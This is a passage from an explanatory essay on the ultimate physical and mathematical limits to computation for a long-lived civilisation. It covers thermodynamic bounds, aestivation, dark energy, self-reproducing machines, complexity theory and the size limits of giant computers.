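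These assumptions are very generous. The machines convert matter into radiation completely, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and nothing is lost on the way except through the expansion of the universe. A civilisation that stayed at home would have far less energy to use. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, by Ćirković and Radujkov, applies the same formula to a planetary system with the mass of the Sun and gets at most 7 × 10^69 bits at the cosmic background radiation's present temperature of 2.7 K.

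The bound is too strict in one respect, though, because it assumes that every bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, which ignores reversible computing. Reilly and Lloyd's ideal machine, with one error in 10^15 steps, would raise the total to around 10^133 steps. The figure of 10^120 is better understood as a limit on how many errors can be corrected and records overwritten.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. Starting from a single bit, 600 years allow 400 doublings of 18 months each, which gives 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120 bits. Lloyd estimated that all the world's computers performed at most 10^31 operations in the two years before his calculation in 2001. Starting from that figure instead leaves about 300 doublings, or less than 450 years, if each operation counts as one bit processed.

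Other kinds of exponential growth run into the same problem. Sandberg and Manheim calculate in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would be 10^860 times as large after 100,000 years. The matter that a civilisation could reach by spreading at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time, and eventually more slowly.

### The universe so far, and what anyone can specify about it

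Lloyd made a similar calculation for the past and found that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. To calculate the number of operations, he took the energy of all the matter within the distance light could have travelled, applied the Margolus–Levitin limit and multiplied by the age of the universe. He calculated the number of bits from the entropy this matter would have if it all turned into radiation. Storing information in gravity as well might raise the number of bits to 10^120, but this figure is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

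Lloyd's total for the past is close to Krauss and Starkman's for the future partly by coincidence. Apart from numerical factors, both equal (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. For Lloyd, t is the age of the universe, and for Krauss and Starkman it is 1/H. These times are similar at present because humans happen to live when dark energy is starting to dominate.

In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, the physicist Paul Davies applies these totals to the laws of physics. He starts from Landauer's view that a law of physics should not depend on calculations that nothing in the universe could carry out. Davies argues that if predicting a system's behaviour would take more than 10^120 bits of processing, the laws governing its particles do not fully determine what it does. That would leave room for further laws that apply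 only to complex systems. He estimates that if dark energy is constant, the universe can never contain more than about 10^122 bits of information.

Davies uses the example of a protein, a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acid. A chain of n amino acids has 20^n possible sequences, and if each amino acid can take five orientations, each sequence has 5^n possible shapes. The product is 10^(2n), which exceeds 10^120 when n is more than 60. Counting only sequences raises the threshold to 92. Since real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids, Davies suggests that life begins to work at roughly the size where a molecule's behaviour can no longer be predicted from its parts.

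This is weak evidence for new laws. Predicting what one protein does requires a calculation for that protein only, however many other proteins are possible. Davies himself notes that real proteins fold much faster than they could by trying every shape, and that a calculation can take shortcuts too. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now routinely predict the shapes of proteins with hundreds of amino acids.

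The totals do limit exhaustive search. Trying 10^120 possibilities covers every combination of about 400 yes-or-no choices, and reversible computing at the error rate above would raise this only to about 440. A design with much more than 400 bits of functional information is therefore too rare to find by blind trial, even with all the energy a civilisation could ever collect. To find more intricate designs, a civilisation has to build them up from earlier ones or understand the problem well enough to skip most of the possibilities.

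### Whether it pays to wait

If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilisation might do better to save its energy for when the universe is colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season, and suggest it as a reason why astronomers see no other civilisations. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background radiation will have cooled from 2.7 K to the temperature of the cosmological horizon. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computing in that era than the mass of the whole observable universe could now.

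The paper's detailed cases are more modest, because a working computer heats itself. A civilisation the size of a supercluster, 160 million light years in radius, would settle at 2.8 × 10^-11 K if it used just one watt, which is 10^19 times the temperature of the cosmological horizon. To work near 10^-30 K, it would have to pause for 10^17 years after every erasure to let the heat escape.

Sandberg and colleagues consider a design that runs at 10^-8 K more realistic. Below that temperature, most errors come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not prevent. This design could erase 10^93 bits, about 300 million times as many as the same energy would allow at today's background temperature. But it would need 5.7 × 10^44 years, and protons may not last that long.

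*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that a civilisation has no reason to wait for the universe to cool before computing, because its stores can absorb entropy as well as supply energy. If the entropy of N erased bits could go only into background radiation at temperature T, the computer would have to give off heat of NkT ln 2, and waiting for a colder sky would reduce that heat.

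Real matter can absorb a great deal. The universe is full of hot stars, cold planets and thin gas that are far from equilibrium with one another. A store with entropy S, whose entropy could be as high as S_max, has room for the entropy of

(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

erased bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, now or in a trillion years.

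An engine running on the temperature difference between two insulated litres of water, one at 77°C and the other at 27°C, can erase bits and put the resulting entropy into the cooler water until both litres are at 52°C. In the ideal case, this erases about 2.6 × 10^24 bits. No heat has gone into the sky, so the water still has all its energy, which the civilisation can use when the sky is colder. In Bennett and colleagues' simple model, with perfect insulation, waiting until the sky reached the horizon's temperature would allow around 10^59 further erasures. Each erasure made today reduces that number by one, so the total loss is negligible.

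Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilisation would waste most of its potential computation by letting its heat escape into today's sky, and they identify two conditions under which waiting helps. The civilisation must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop any of it from wasting negentropy. It must also have used up all the differences within that matter, leaving everything at the same temperature. The only remaining resource is then the difference between the warm matter and the cooling sky. The civilisation would gain almost nothing by exploiting each tiny drop in the sky's temperature as it came, because the number of erasures each drop allows is proportional to the square of the drop. If it waited for the coldest sky, it would gain a number of erasures proportional to 1/T, where T is the sky's temperature at that point.

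Even at that stage, the civilisation could put off waiting by building large empty boxes. The radiation inside a box is at the same temperature as the sky, but the civilisation controls this radiation and can use it to absorb entropy without losing anything. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when no matter is left to build with.

The rebuttal therefore affects when a civilisation would act more than how much it could compute in total. Most of the erasures might still happen in the cold far future, but a civilisation that wanted as many as possible would start gathering matter and preventing waste long before then. Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson's summary of the rebuttal, adds that slow computing saves negentropy, which is another reason to start early. Most starlight, for example, is now wasted because it disappears into empty space. Sandberg and colleagues had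 argued that this hardly matters, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass in its lifetime. Their argument works only if the civilisation can later turn the rest of the star's mass into energy.

Sandberg and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarised the argument fairly. Sandberg and colleagues also acknowledged in the original paper that a civilisation could use ordered matter instead of energy to erase information, but they assumed that making such matter would take work unless the civilisation found it ready-made. The critics argue that the present universe already contains huge amounts of it.

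A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that some heat always leaks out, so entropy stored in a reservoir would not stay there. But leaks would also drain a sleeping civilisation's stores. Bennett and colleagues are more cautious about the very far future. Their model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation, the limits of insulation and the finite size of atoms, and they are not sure that a realistic model would still show a gain from waiting.

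### If dark energy is weakening

The lowest temperature exists only if the density of dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and w is exactly −1 if that density is constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out as space expands but still speeds up the expansion. If w is above −1/3, it no longer speeds up the expansion.

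Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, showed signs in 2024, and stronger signs in 2025, that dark energy is weakening. Combined with other data, the 2025 results disagreed with a constant dark energy density by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue, which is less than the five physicists usually want before they announce a discovery.

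If dark energy weakens over time, a finite store of energy could support endless computation, and the bound of 10^120 bits would no longer hold. Freese and Kinney showed in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that for any fixed w above −1, the horizon keeps receding and its temperature falls as 1/t. Dyson's hibernating civilisation needs to cool only a little faster than t^(−1/3), so the sky would stay cold enough for it. The same applies to some models in which w changes. Because even a w of −0.9999 would be enough, no measurement of w could be precise enough to prove the bound right, though measurements might show that it is wrong.

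Krauss and Starkman argued in 1999 that Dyson's scheme would fail in any expanding universe. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and eventually breaks, and nobody would be awake to repair it. They also argued more generally that every computation that gives off heat leaves the system in a lower energy state, and that a finite system has a limited number of lower states. Freese and Kinney answer that a growing horizon keeps making lower states available because it allows ever longer wavelengths. They call this argument speculative, and they have no specific answer to the problem of the broken alarm clock.

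A civilisation's memory would remain finite as long as the expansion is accelerating, because matter beyond the horizon stays out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues put the practical limit for the matter in a supercluster at about 10^69 bits. A memory that size could still go through 2^(10^69) states before it had to repeat one, far more than 10^120. If dark energy weakens, the limit on logical depth could therefore rise enormously while the limit on description length hardly changes.

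If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the horizon would disappear and the amount of matter within reach could grow without limit. Sandberg and Manheim think that settlement could then continue for as long as matter lasts. Krauss and Starkman doubt that a civilisation could collect infinite energy even without a horizon, because the expansion thins matter out faster than machines can gather it.

If dark energy's w were below −1, the horizon's temperature would rise with time and the bounds on computation would be much tighter. Krauss and Starkman found that at w = −1.2, computing where the energy is collected could be up to 10^10 times as productive as sending the energy home. If dark energy eventually became attractive, the universe might collapse. *The Beginning and the End* describes the physicist Frank Tipler's "omega point" models, in which a collapsing universe allows unlimited memory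 and computing steps before it ends, but no observations so far suggest the particular kind of collapse these models require.

The new data from galaxy surveys show only how the universe has expanded so far, and a formula that fits the last ten billion years may not hold for the next trillion. Even if the sky keeps getting colder, a civilisation's hardware has to last. Many theories predict that protons decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter. Dyson calculated that if they don't, atoms in even the hardest solids will slip past one another by quantum tunnelling, so that after about 10^65 years every rock behaves like a liquid. An endless civilisation would have to keep rebuilding its memory from the same limited stock of atoms, and each rebuilding would use up some of its negentropy.

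## Limits from logic and mathematics

A civilisation that lasts has to keep rebuilding itself, and each generation of machines has to be at least as capable as the one before. In the 1940s it was not obvious that this was possible even in principle. Living things descend from much simpler ancestors, so complexity can increase over generations. But a factory is more complicated than the things it makes, because it needs a full description of the product and the means to assemble it. By that reasoning, machines that build machines should get simpler with every generation.

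John von Neumann discussed this puzzle in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. The lectures appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean a machine's ability to do difficult things, which is closer to functional information than to description length.

### A machine that builds its equal

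Von Neumann imagined a machine with three units, floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. The parts came in a dozen or so kinds, such as girders, switches, muscles, and tools that weld or cut.

- The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one description into two without interpreting it.
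- The controller, C, runs the copier, then the constructor, then ties the new machine to the spare description and cuts both loose.

If the description is of A + B + C, the three units produce a second A + B + C with its own copy of the description, and this second set can reproduce in the same way. None of the three units can reproduce on its own.

The machine both follows its description as instructions and copies it without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite regress, because a description that also covered itself would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann's description covers only A + B + C, and the copier duplicates the description. Cells use their DNA in much the same way, though biologists did not know this in 1949.

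So far the offspring is only the parent's equal. To let offspring exceed their parents, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which could be anything, and extended the description to include it. A random change to the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. A change to the part that covers D produces a machine with a different unit, D′, which still reproduces and passes D′ on. Since the constructor can build whatever the code can describe, D′ may be larger and more capable than D. The parent can build it from a longer description without extra machinery.

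### The threshold

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and that this process can become "explosive". He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach that level, but said that he had no good estimate.

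The number of parts a self-reproducing machine needs depends heavily on what counts as a part. If every part were a complete robot arm, a handful might be enough. In a computer that provides memory, energy and a copying instruction, a program of fewer than a hundred instructions can copy itself. Von Neumann also assumed ready-made parts, and he put off the question of fuel. His argument removes a logical objection to self-reproducing industry, but it does not cover how to make the parts from ore.

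In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), Barry McMullin argues that von Neumann wanted to explain how machines could become more complex. He says later readers thought the question was how a machine could copy itself, which is easy in a sufficiently supportive environment, and so wondered why von Neumann's answer was so elaborate. Von Neumann showed that a series of small heritable changes can lead from simple self-reproducing machines to far more complicated ones, but not that a population would ever evolve that way. That depends on which machines survive, and his were so fragile that almost any disturbance would destroy them.

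Von Neumann's statements support this. In his later manuscript, he promised to prove that machines can construct and reproduce other machines, and he replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, each with 29 possible states. He promised much less on whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, because nobody had defined "efficiency" well enough. He stopped work on the manuscript in 1953, before the design was complete, and Burks supplied the rest.

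The engineers Pierre Kabamba and Galip Ulsoy later formalised the threshold as a theorem. They give each machine a "generation rank", which measures its ability to produce machines that can produce others. A toolmaking plant whose tools can make only spoons would rank above its tools, and the tools above the spoons. They prove that in most cases rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. A line of machines can avoid this if and only if its founder's rank reaches a particular threshold. From that threshold they derive a minimum amount of information and a minimum length for the founder's description.

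They applied this to a simulated robot arm that assembles a copy of itself from components. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, reproduction succeeded. The threshold therefore depends partly on accuracy as well as size, and a population of machines that had reached it could fall below it again if its error correction deteriorated.

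Von Neumann also worried about errors. A brain of 10^10 neurons that each fire ten times a second performs about 2 × 10^20 firings in sixty years. If a single misfire were fatal, the error rate would have to be no more than about one in 10^20 firings, which he thought no component could achieve. A large system therefore has to work around its faults, whereas the computers of his day stopped at each one. He suspected that artificial machines might be close to the greatest complexity they could reach without a deeper theory, but added that saying so could sound ridiculous five years later.

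### What a sealed system can add to its description

Von Neumann's machines can gain parts and abilities for as long as their descriptions keep getting longer. But a deterministic system with no outside input can produce almost none of the extra description this growth requires.

Suppose a society starts in state M₀ and follows fixed laws S, with nothing entering from outside. Its state after t steps, M_t, has a simple recipe: start from M₀, apply S, and stop after t steps. A program that follows this recipe needs to contain only M₀, S, the number t and a few lines of instructions. The state's description length, K, cannot exceed the length of that program, so

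K(M_t) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + c,

where c is a constant. Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. A society that took 10^15 steps a second for a trillion years could therefore add only about 115 bits to its description length, as much as fourteen letters of ordinary computer text.

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) gives this inequality and proves its converse. If a system never repeats a state, running it until a given state appears recovers t. The description lengths of the state and of t therefore differ by at most a constant, so the state's description length can grow beyond that constant only if t's does.

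The bound applies to the whole sealed system, and a part can have a longer description than the whole. Marcus Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a library holding every possible book contains no information. A few lines of code can generate the whole library, but specifying one book requires a shelf number about as long as its text. A civilisation in one corner of a sealed deterministic world could likewise have a long description, balanced by the waste and debris it left elsewhere.

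No real civilisation is sealed. Starlight and the thermal motion of atoms provide as many random bits as it could use. A recorder that stored a kilobyte of static every second would add about 8,000 bits a second to the civilisation's description length without making it more organised, because random strings are shallow. Hutter also notes that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like noise. An outsider who measured only description length therefore could not distinguish an efficient archive from one full of noise.

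Random input becomes useful when something selects from it. Selection keeps copying errors that improve D in the description and removes those that ruin it. This builds up functional information, which the bound for sealed systems does not restrict. For example, only one string of a million digits is the beginning of pi, so it has the maximum functional information for the task of storing those digits, over three million bits. Yet a short program can print it. Given enough computing, a society could similarly derive excellent designs from a short statement of the problem.

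Logical depth can grow in a sealed system too, since it measures the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce a string. Bennett's method for making deep strings runs every program below a certain length for T steps, records which n-bit strings they print, and outputs the first n-bit string that none of them printed. No program below that length can print this string within T steps. The method itself can be written as a short program, so the string has a short description but necessarily takes a long time to compute from it. The method is slow because the number of programs to run doubles with each extra bit of program length. Bennett linked the question of whether deep strings can be made more efficiently to a major open problem, whether every problem solvable with modest memory is also solvable in modest time.

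### Growth without a timetable

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues ask what it would take for a deterministic system to keep growing more complex forever. Their weaker definition of open-ended evolution requires only that every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. A program that counts upwards from one meets this definition because its numbers get longer, even though it isn't creative. They therefore define a strong form, in which complexity keeps rising and never falls much.

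They also need a measure that gives random strings a low score. One they use is sophistication, which splits an object's description into a rule and leftover noise and counts only the length of the rule. They call a system adapted when its state contains nearly all the information needed to describe its environment. The environment may keep changing, so the system has to adapt repeatedly.

Their main theorem is that if such a system shows strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute the times at which it becomes adapted. If one could, a fixed rule plus the number i would be enough to reproduce the i-th adapted state. For infinitely many values of i, the number has no pattern, so the state is a fixed rule plus noise. Its sophistication can then exceed a constant by no more than about log log i, which is less than 9 even when i is 10^120. Complexity would keep falling back to almost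 nothing, which the strong definition rules out. Even a partial algorithm can find only a finite number of the adapted states.

This theorem limits prediction more than growth. A society whose organisation kept increasing could not have a method for predicting all its future successes. It would have to live through them or run a simulation that took just as many steps.

The theorem's relevance to real machines is less clear. It assumes infinitely many possible states, but a civilisation with finite memory has only finitely many. Anyone could in principle predict such a civilisation by running a copy until it repeated a state, though in practice that would take far too long. The paper's only example is also impossible to build. It consists of digital organisms, based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that compete to approximate the busy beaver function, the longest time that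 any halting program of a given length can run. Running the example exactly would require a general method for telling which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that none exists. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suspect that their result holds for every suitable measure of complexity, but they have not extended it to Bennett's logical depth, and they acknowledge that his method for producing deep strings seems to contradict their conjecture.

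A forum essay, *You Gotta Be Dumb to Live Forever*, treats the busy beaver function as a ceiling on complexity and von Neumann's threshold as a floor. It argues that the programs that compute the most for their size always halt and are very fragile, so anything that persists must be less clever than it could be. The ceiling applies to a single program of fixed length that eventually halts. The argument is at most a suggestive analogy for a civilisation, because a civilisation can lengthen its programs and doesn't need to halt.

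### Problems too large to search

Even with no logical barrier to growth, a civilisation might need answers that take too long to find. For many problems, checking a proposed answer is easy, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra choice. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of values to a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition names three variables and is met if at least one of them has the required value. NP is the class of problems with answers that are quick to check, and P is the class with answers that are quick to find. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

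If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the Sun's whole output could power about 10^47 operations a second. That is 3 × 10^54 operations a year, or about 2^181. At one combination per operation, a computer using all that power could test every combination of 181 yes-or-no choices in a year. Using the output of a galaxy of 10^11 such stars would add only 37 choices, because each extra choice doubles the work.

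Better algorithms help more than extra stars do. For 3-SAT with n variables, the PPSZ algorithm needs only about 1.308^n steps in the worst case. The last column of the table omits smaller factors in PPSZ's running time.

| Computing available | Cases tried one by one | Choices covered | 3-SAT variables with PPSZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star for a year | 2^181 | 181 | about 470 |
| 10^11 stars for a year | 2^218 | 218 | about 560 |
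| 10^11 stars for ten billion years | 2^251 | 251 | about 650 |
| Krauss and Starkman's total of 10^120 erased bits | 2^399 | 399 | about 1,000 |

Until October 2026, most researchers assumed that the last column could never grow much faster than the others. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI then released a proof, with a computer-checked version, that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is, apart from smaller factors,

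2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent still increases with n, but as a shrinking fraction of n. Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler one followed within a month.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be 0.97n, hardly better than trying everything. For 10^69 variables, the number of bits a supercluster of galaxies could store, it would be about half of n. The actual algorithm is much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the algorithm's parameters and found that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No memory that physics allows could hold an input large enough for it to do better. Later versions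 may improve on this, but OpenAI's original algorithm, which Szeider analysed, leaves every number in the table unchanged.

The refutation matters more for its effect on the theory, because researchers had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for many other problems, such as finding the largest group in a network whose members are all linked to one another. Those bounds are now unsupported. Other long-standing running times also fell that autumn. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a method that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous best was about n^2.373. Estimates of what a civilisation could never compute are only as reliable as the lower bounds behind them, and for most problems nobody has proved a strong one.

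### Whether near enough is easy

In the essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen argues that hardness results are a poor guide to what intelligent machines can achieve. These results concern exact answers in the worst case, while typical cases are often easy and an approximate answer is often enough. For example, a delivery company does not need proof that its route is the shortest possible. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, but programs can plan tours of millions of cities that are within a few per cent of the optimum.

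The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from OpenAI in October 2026, tests the part of this reply about approximation. A unique game is a network in which every point must be given a colour from a fixed palette. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, finding it is easy, since one can guess the colour of a single point and follow the links. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard when even a tiny fraction of the rules must be broken. With a large enough palette, he proposed, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can.

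Much of the theory of approximation depended on this statement. One example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A civilisation would face it when assigning radio transmitters to two channels so that as few neighbours as possible interfere. A random division separates half the links on average. A better method uses semidefinite programming to represent each point as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, with linked arrows pointing as far apart as possible, and then slices the space at random to form the two groups. For any network, this separates on average at least 87.8 per cent as many links as the best possible division.

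The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and that similar limits apply to a wide range of other problems. Aaronson reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years working towards a proof, observed that the new work also establishes these limits directly for Max Cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems, including 3-SAT. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can therefore improve on the best guarantees that a standard technique from the 1990s gives for these problems.

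Gwern's reply still holds fairly well. A guarantee of 87.8 per cent in the worst case is good enough for most engineering, and ordinary networks usually allow much better results. The theorem limits only what a program can guarantee, so it does not prevent one from finding a nearly perfect division of any network that a civilisation actually has.

Approximation helps much less with some other problems. The closest vector problem is to find the point in a regular, many-dimensional lattice that is nearest to a given target off the lattice. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (Aaronson, 2026) lists, among the results for August, an AI proof that this problem is hard to approximate even within a factor that grows as a power of the number of dimensions. An answer that is 88 per cent right may be worthless for breaking a cipher or proving a theorem. Typical cases are not always easy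 either, since cipher designers look for problems in which a randomly chosen case is hard.

A civilisation can often choose designs that avoid computationally hard problems, as engineers do when they pick a structure whose strength they know how to calculate. Hardness would then rule out many optimal designs without ruling out complex ones, since living organisms became complex without ever finding an optimum.

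All these results depend on whether P equals NP, because an NP-hard problem would have a quick solution if it did. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not settle the question, because an algorithm can beat 2^(cn) for every c and still be far slower than any fixed power of n. The problem was still open in late 2026, when *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) mentioned an interview about when AI would solve it. Even a proof that P equals NP might make no practical difference. A method that took n^1000 steps would count as quick, but it would need about 10^301 steps for a two-bit input, far more than Krauss and Starkman's 10^120.

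## How large one tightly connected mind can grow

A civilisation can divide a large search among many machines because each can test its own candidates without waiting for the others. A single mind is harder to divide because it has to combine information from all its parts to form one plan, and this takes longer the further apart they are. A larger mind also has more trouble shedding heat and supporting its own weight. Sandberg's review of giant computers estimates how large a mind could grow before each of these problems stopped it.

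### Delay

Sandberg compares delay with speed of thought using the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time),

where the cycle time is how long one part takes over a basic step. S is roughly the number of steps each part performs while a signal crosses the whole system. In a human brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second and a nerve cell's cycle lasts about a millisecond, so S is about 1. A microprocessor of 1999 had an S of 0.001 to 0.01, which means that signals crossed it well within one cycle. Sandberg puts the internet at about 3, but this assumes a cycle of around a millisecond. In the nanosecond cycles of the computers connected to it, the internet's S would be in the millions.

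If a mind has to act as a whole every 100 milliseconds, roughly as a human mind does, it can span at most 30,000 kilometres, which is the distance light travels in that time and more than twice the diameter of the Earth. A mind running a million times faster would have 100 nanoseconds and could span 30 metres. These figures allow only for a one-way signal. If the distant parts have to reply, the distances halve. Optical fibre, which carries light at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cuts them by another third.

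The world would seem much larger to fast minds. A message through fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the opposite side of the Earth. A mind a million times faster than a human one would experience that delay as more than a day, and a radio message to Mars would take nearly six subjective years even when the planet is closest to Earth.

### Heat

A solid ball produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface. If each cubic metre produces P watts and the surface has temperature T, the two balance when

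(4/3)πr³P = 4πr²σT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴. The largest possible radius is therefore

r = 3σT⁴/P.

Sandberg guesses that molecular machinery could withstand about 1,000 K. This limits the ball's radius to 170/P kilometres, where P is the heat output in watts per cubic metre, provided that heat flows easily from the centre to the surface. His later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the human brain's heat output as about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, which would limit the radius to 12 metres. At the 100 watts per cubic centimetre he assumes for a processor, the limit would be less than 2 millimetres.

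For a fast mind, heat is a tighter limit than delay. Suppose a mind is as densely packed as a brain and uses as much energy per operation, but runs a million times faster. At 1,000 K, its radius could be at most about 12 micrometres. Even if each operation used only Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, the radius could be at most about 2.5 metres, compared with the 15 metres that delay allows.

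Coolant can carry heat from the interior to radiators much larger than the ball's own surface, but the pipes take up space. The post considers a ball of quantum-dot circuits, which represent bits by the positions of electrons. If the ball had a radius of one kilometre and ran at full speed, pipes would fill over 99 per cent of its volume. Radiators also help only if they make the whole machine larger. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) explains that folding the surface does not help, because all the heat must still cross the smallest convex surface around the machine. An ordinary computer's maximum speed therefore grows with the square of its radius, while its volume grows with the cube.

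Reversible computing improves on this because it wastes less energy per operation when the machine runs more slowly. If the machine's parts run at speed v, its total heat is proportional to R³v², but its surface can shed heat only in proportion to R². The parts must therefore slow down as 1/√R, and the total computing rate, R³v, grows as R^2.5. Earley proves that no design can do better at any temperature above absolute zero. In the one-kilometre ball, slowing the circuits to 3 per cent of full speed would cut their heat by a factor of a thousand. The pipes would then need only 14 per cent of the volume, and the slower machine would do more than five times as much computing in total.

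However, running slowly does not make a large machine more unified. In a reversible ball a hundred times as wide, each part would run at a tenth of the speed, but signals would take a hundred times as long to cross, so S would be ten times as high.

### Weight

The pressure at the centre of a uniform ball rises with the square of its radius and the square of its density. Sandberg roughly estimates that diamond's chemical bonds would break at 1.6 × 10^11 pascals. A solid diamond ball would reach that pressure at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. Leaving hollow spaces that halve the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the maximum mass.

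A civilisation could also spin the structure, charge its parts so that they repel one another, or support it with circulating streams of magnetic pellets. These methods all have drawbacks. For example, the pellets would lose energy as they changed direction, and a charged structure would attract particles of the opposite charge. Separate machines in orbit avoid the problem of weight and leave plenty of room for radiators, but signals take longer to travel between them.

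At astronomical sizes, the limit is collapse into a black hole. Gravity also slows time deep inside a very heavy machine, as seen from outside. Earley finds that building the machine as a hollow shell limits this slowdown to a factor of at most three. Even so, the computing rate of a reversible machine of radius R grows only as R^1.5 close to collapse, and only as R at still larger sizes.

### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

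Zeus, one of three imaginary machines described in Sandberg's appendix, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, kept at 4 K and powered by fusion reactors outside it. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in one of their picosecond cycles. Each node has about a hundred links. Only one in a hundred of these is long, but the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and wiring fills the interior. The volume of wiring grows with the fourth power of the radius, so a larger Zeus would have to use a greater share of its volume for wires or have fewer long links.

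Uranos is a Dyson sphere around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It contains most of the solar system's matter, excluding the star and all hydrogen and helium, and runs at 395 K. Chronos is a ball of quark matter, far denser than an atomic nucleus. Its builders make it by collapsing half the mass of a star cluster. It runs at about a billion K and shines as brightly as a quasar.

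| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km | 100 km |
| Memory (bits) | 7 × 10^45 | 10^51 | 5 × 10^61 |
| Operations per second | 5 × 10^40 | 6 × 10^45 | 10^85 |
| Bits erased per second | 3 × 10^32 | 10^46 | 7 × 10^53 |
| Typical delay between distant parts | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes | 0.4 milliseconds |
| S | 4 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^20 |

The table's memory and speed figures for Zeus and Uranos are recalculated from the space available, assuming one operation per node per cycle. Sandberg gives speeds of 10^49 and 10^51 operations per second, but he assumes more nodes than either machine has room for. The speeds in the table may be too low, though, because each node could contain many processors.

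Uranos has enough power to erase about one bit per operation, as an ordinary computer might. Zeus can erase only one bit per 200 million operations, so its computation has to be almost entirely reversible. Sandberg suggests using machines like Zeus as archives and a Dyson sphere for processing.

Chronos could not exist. Its core packs 5 × 10^35 kilograms into a radius of 100 kilometres, and that much mass forms a black hole if it fits within about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to hold the core up, but a body that small could not spin fast enough to prevent the collapse.

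### Minds in layers

While a signal crosses Zeus, each node completes about 40 billion steps. Zeus could slow its nodes to match the signals, but that would waste nearly all its speed. Otherwise, its parts have to work on their own between messages. Beyond a certain size, then, a mind can think faster only by splitting into semi-independent parts.

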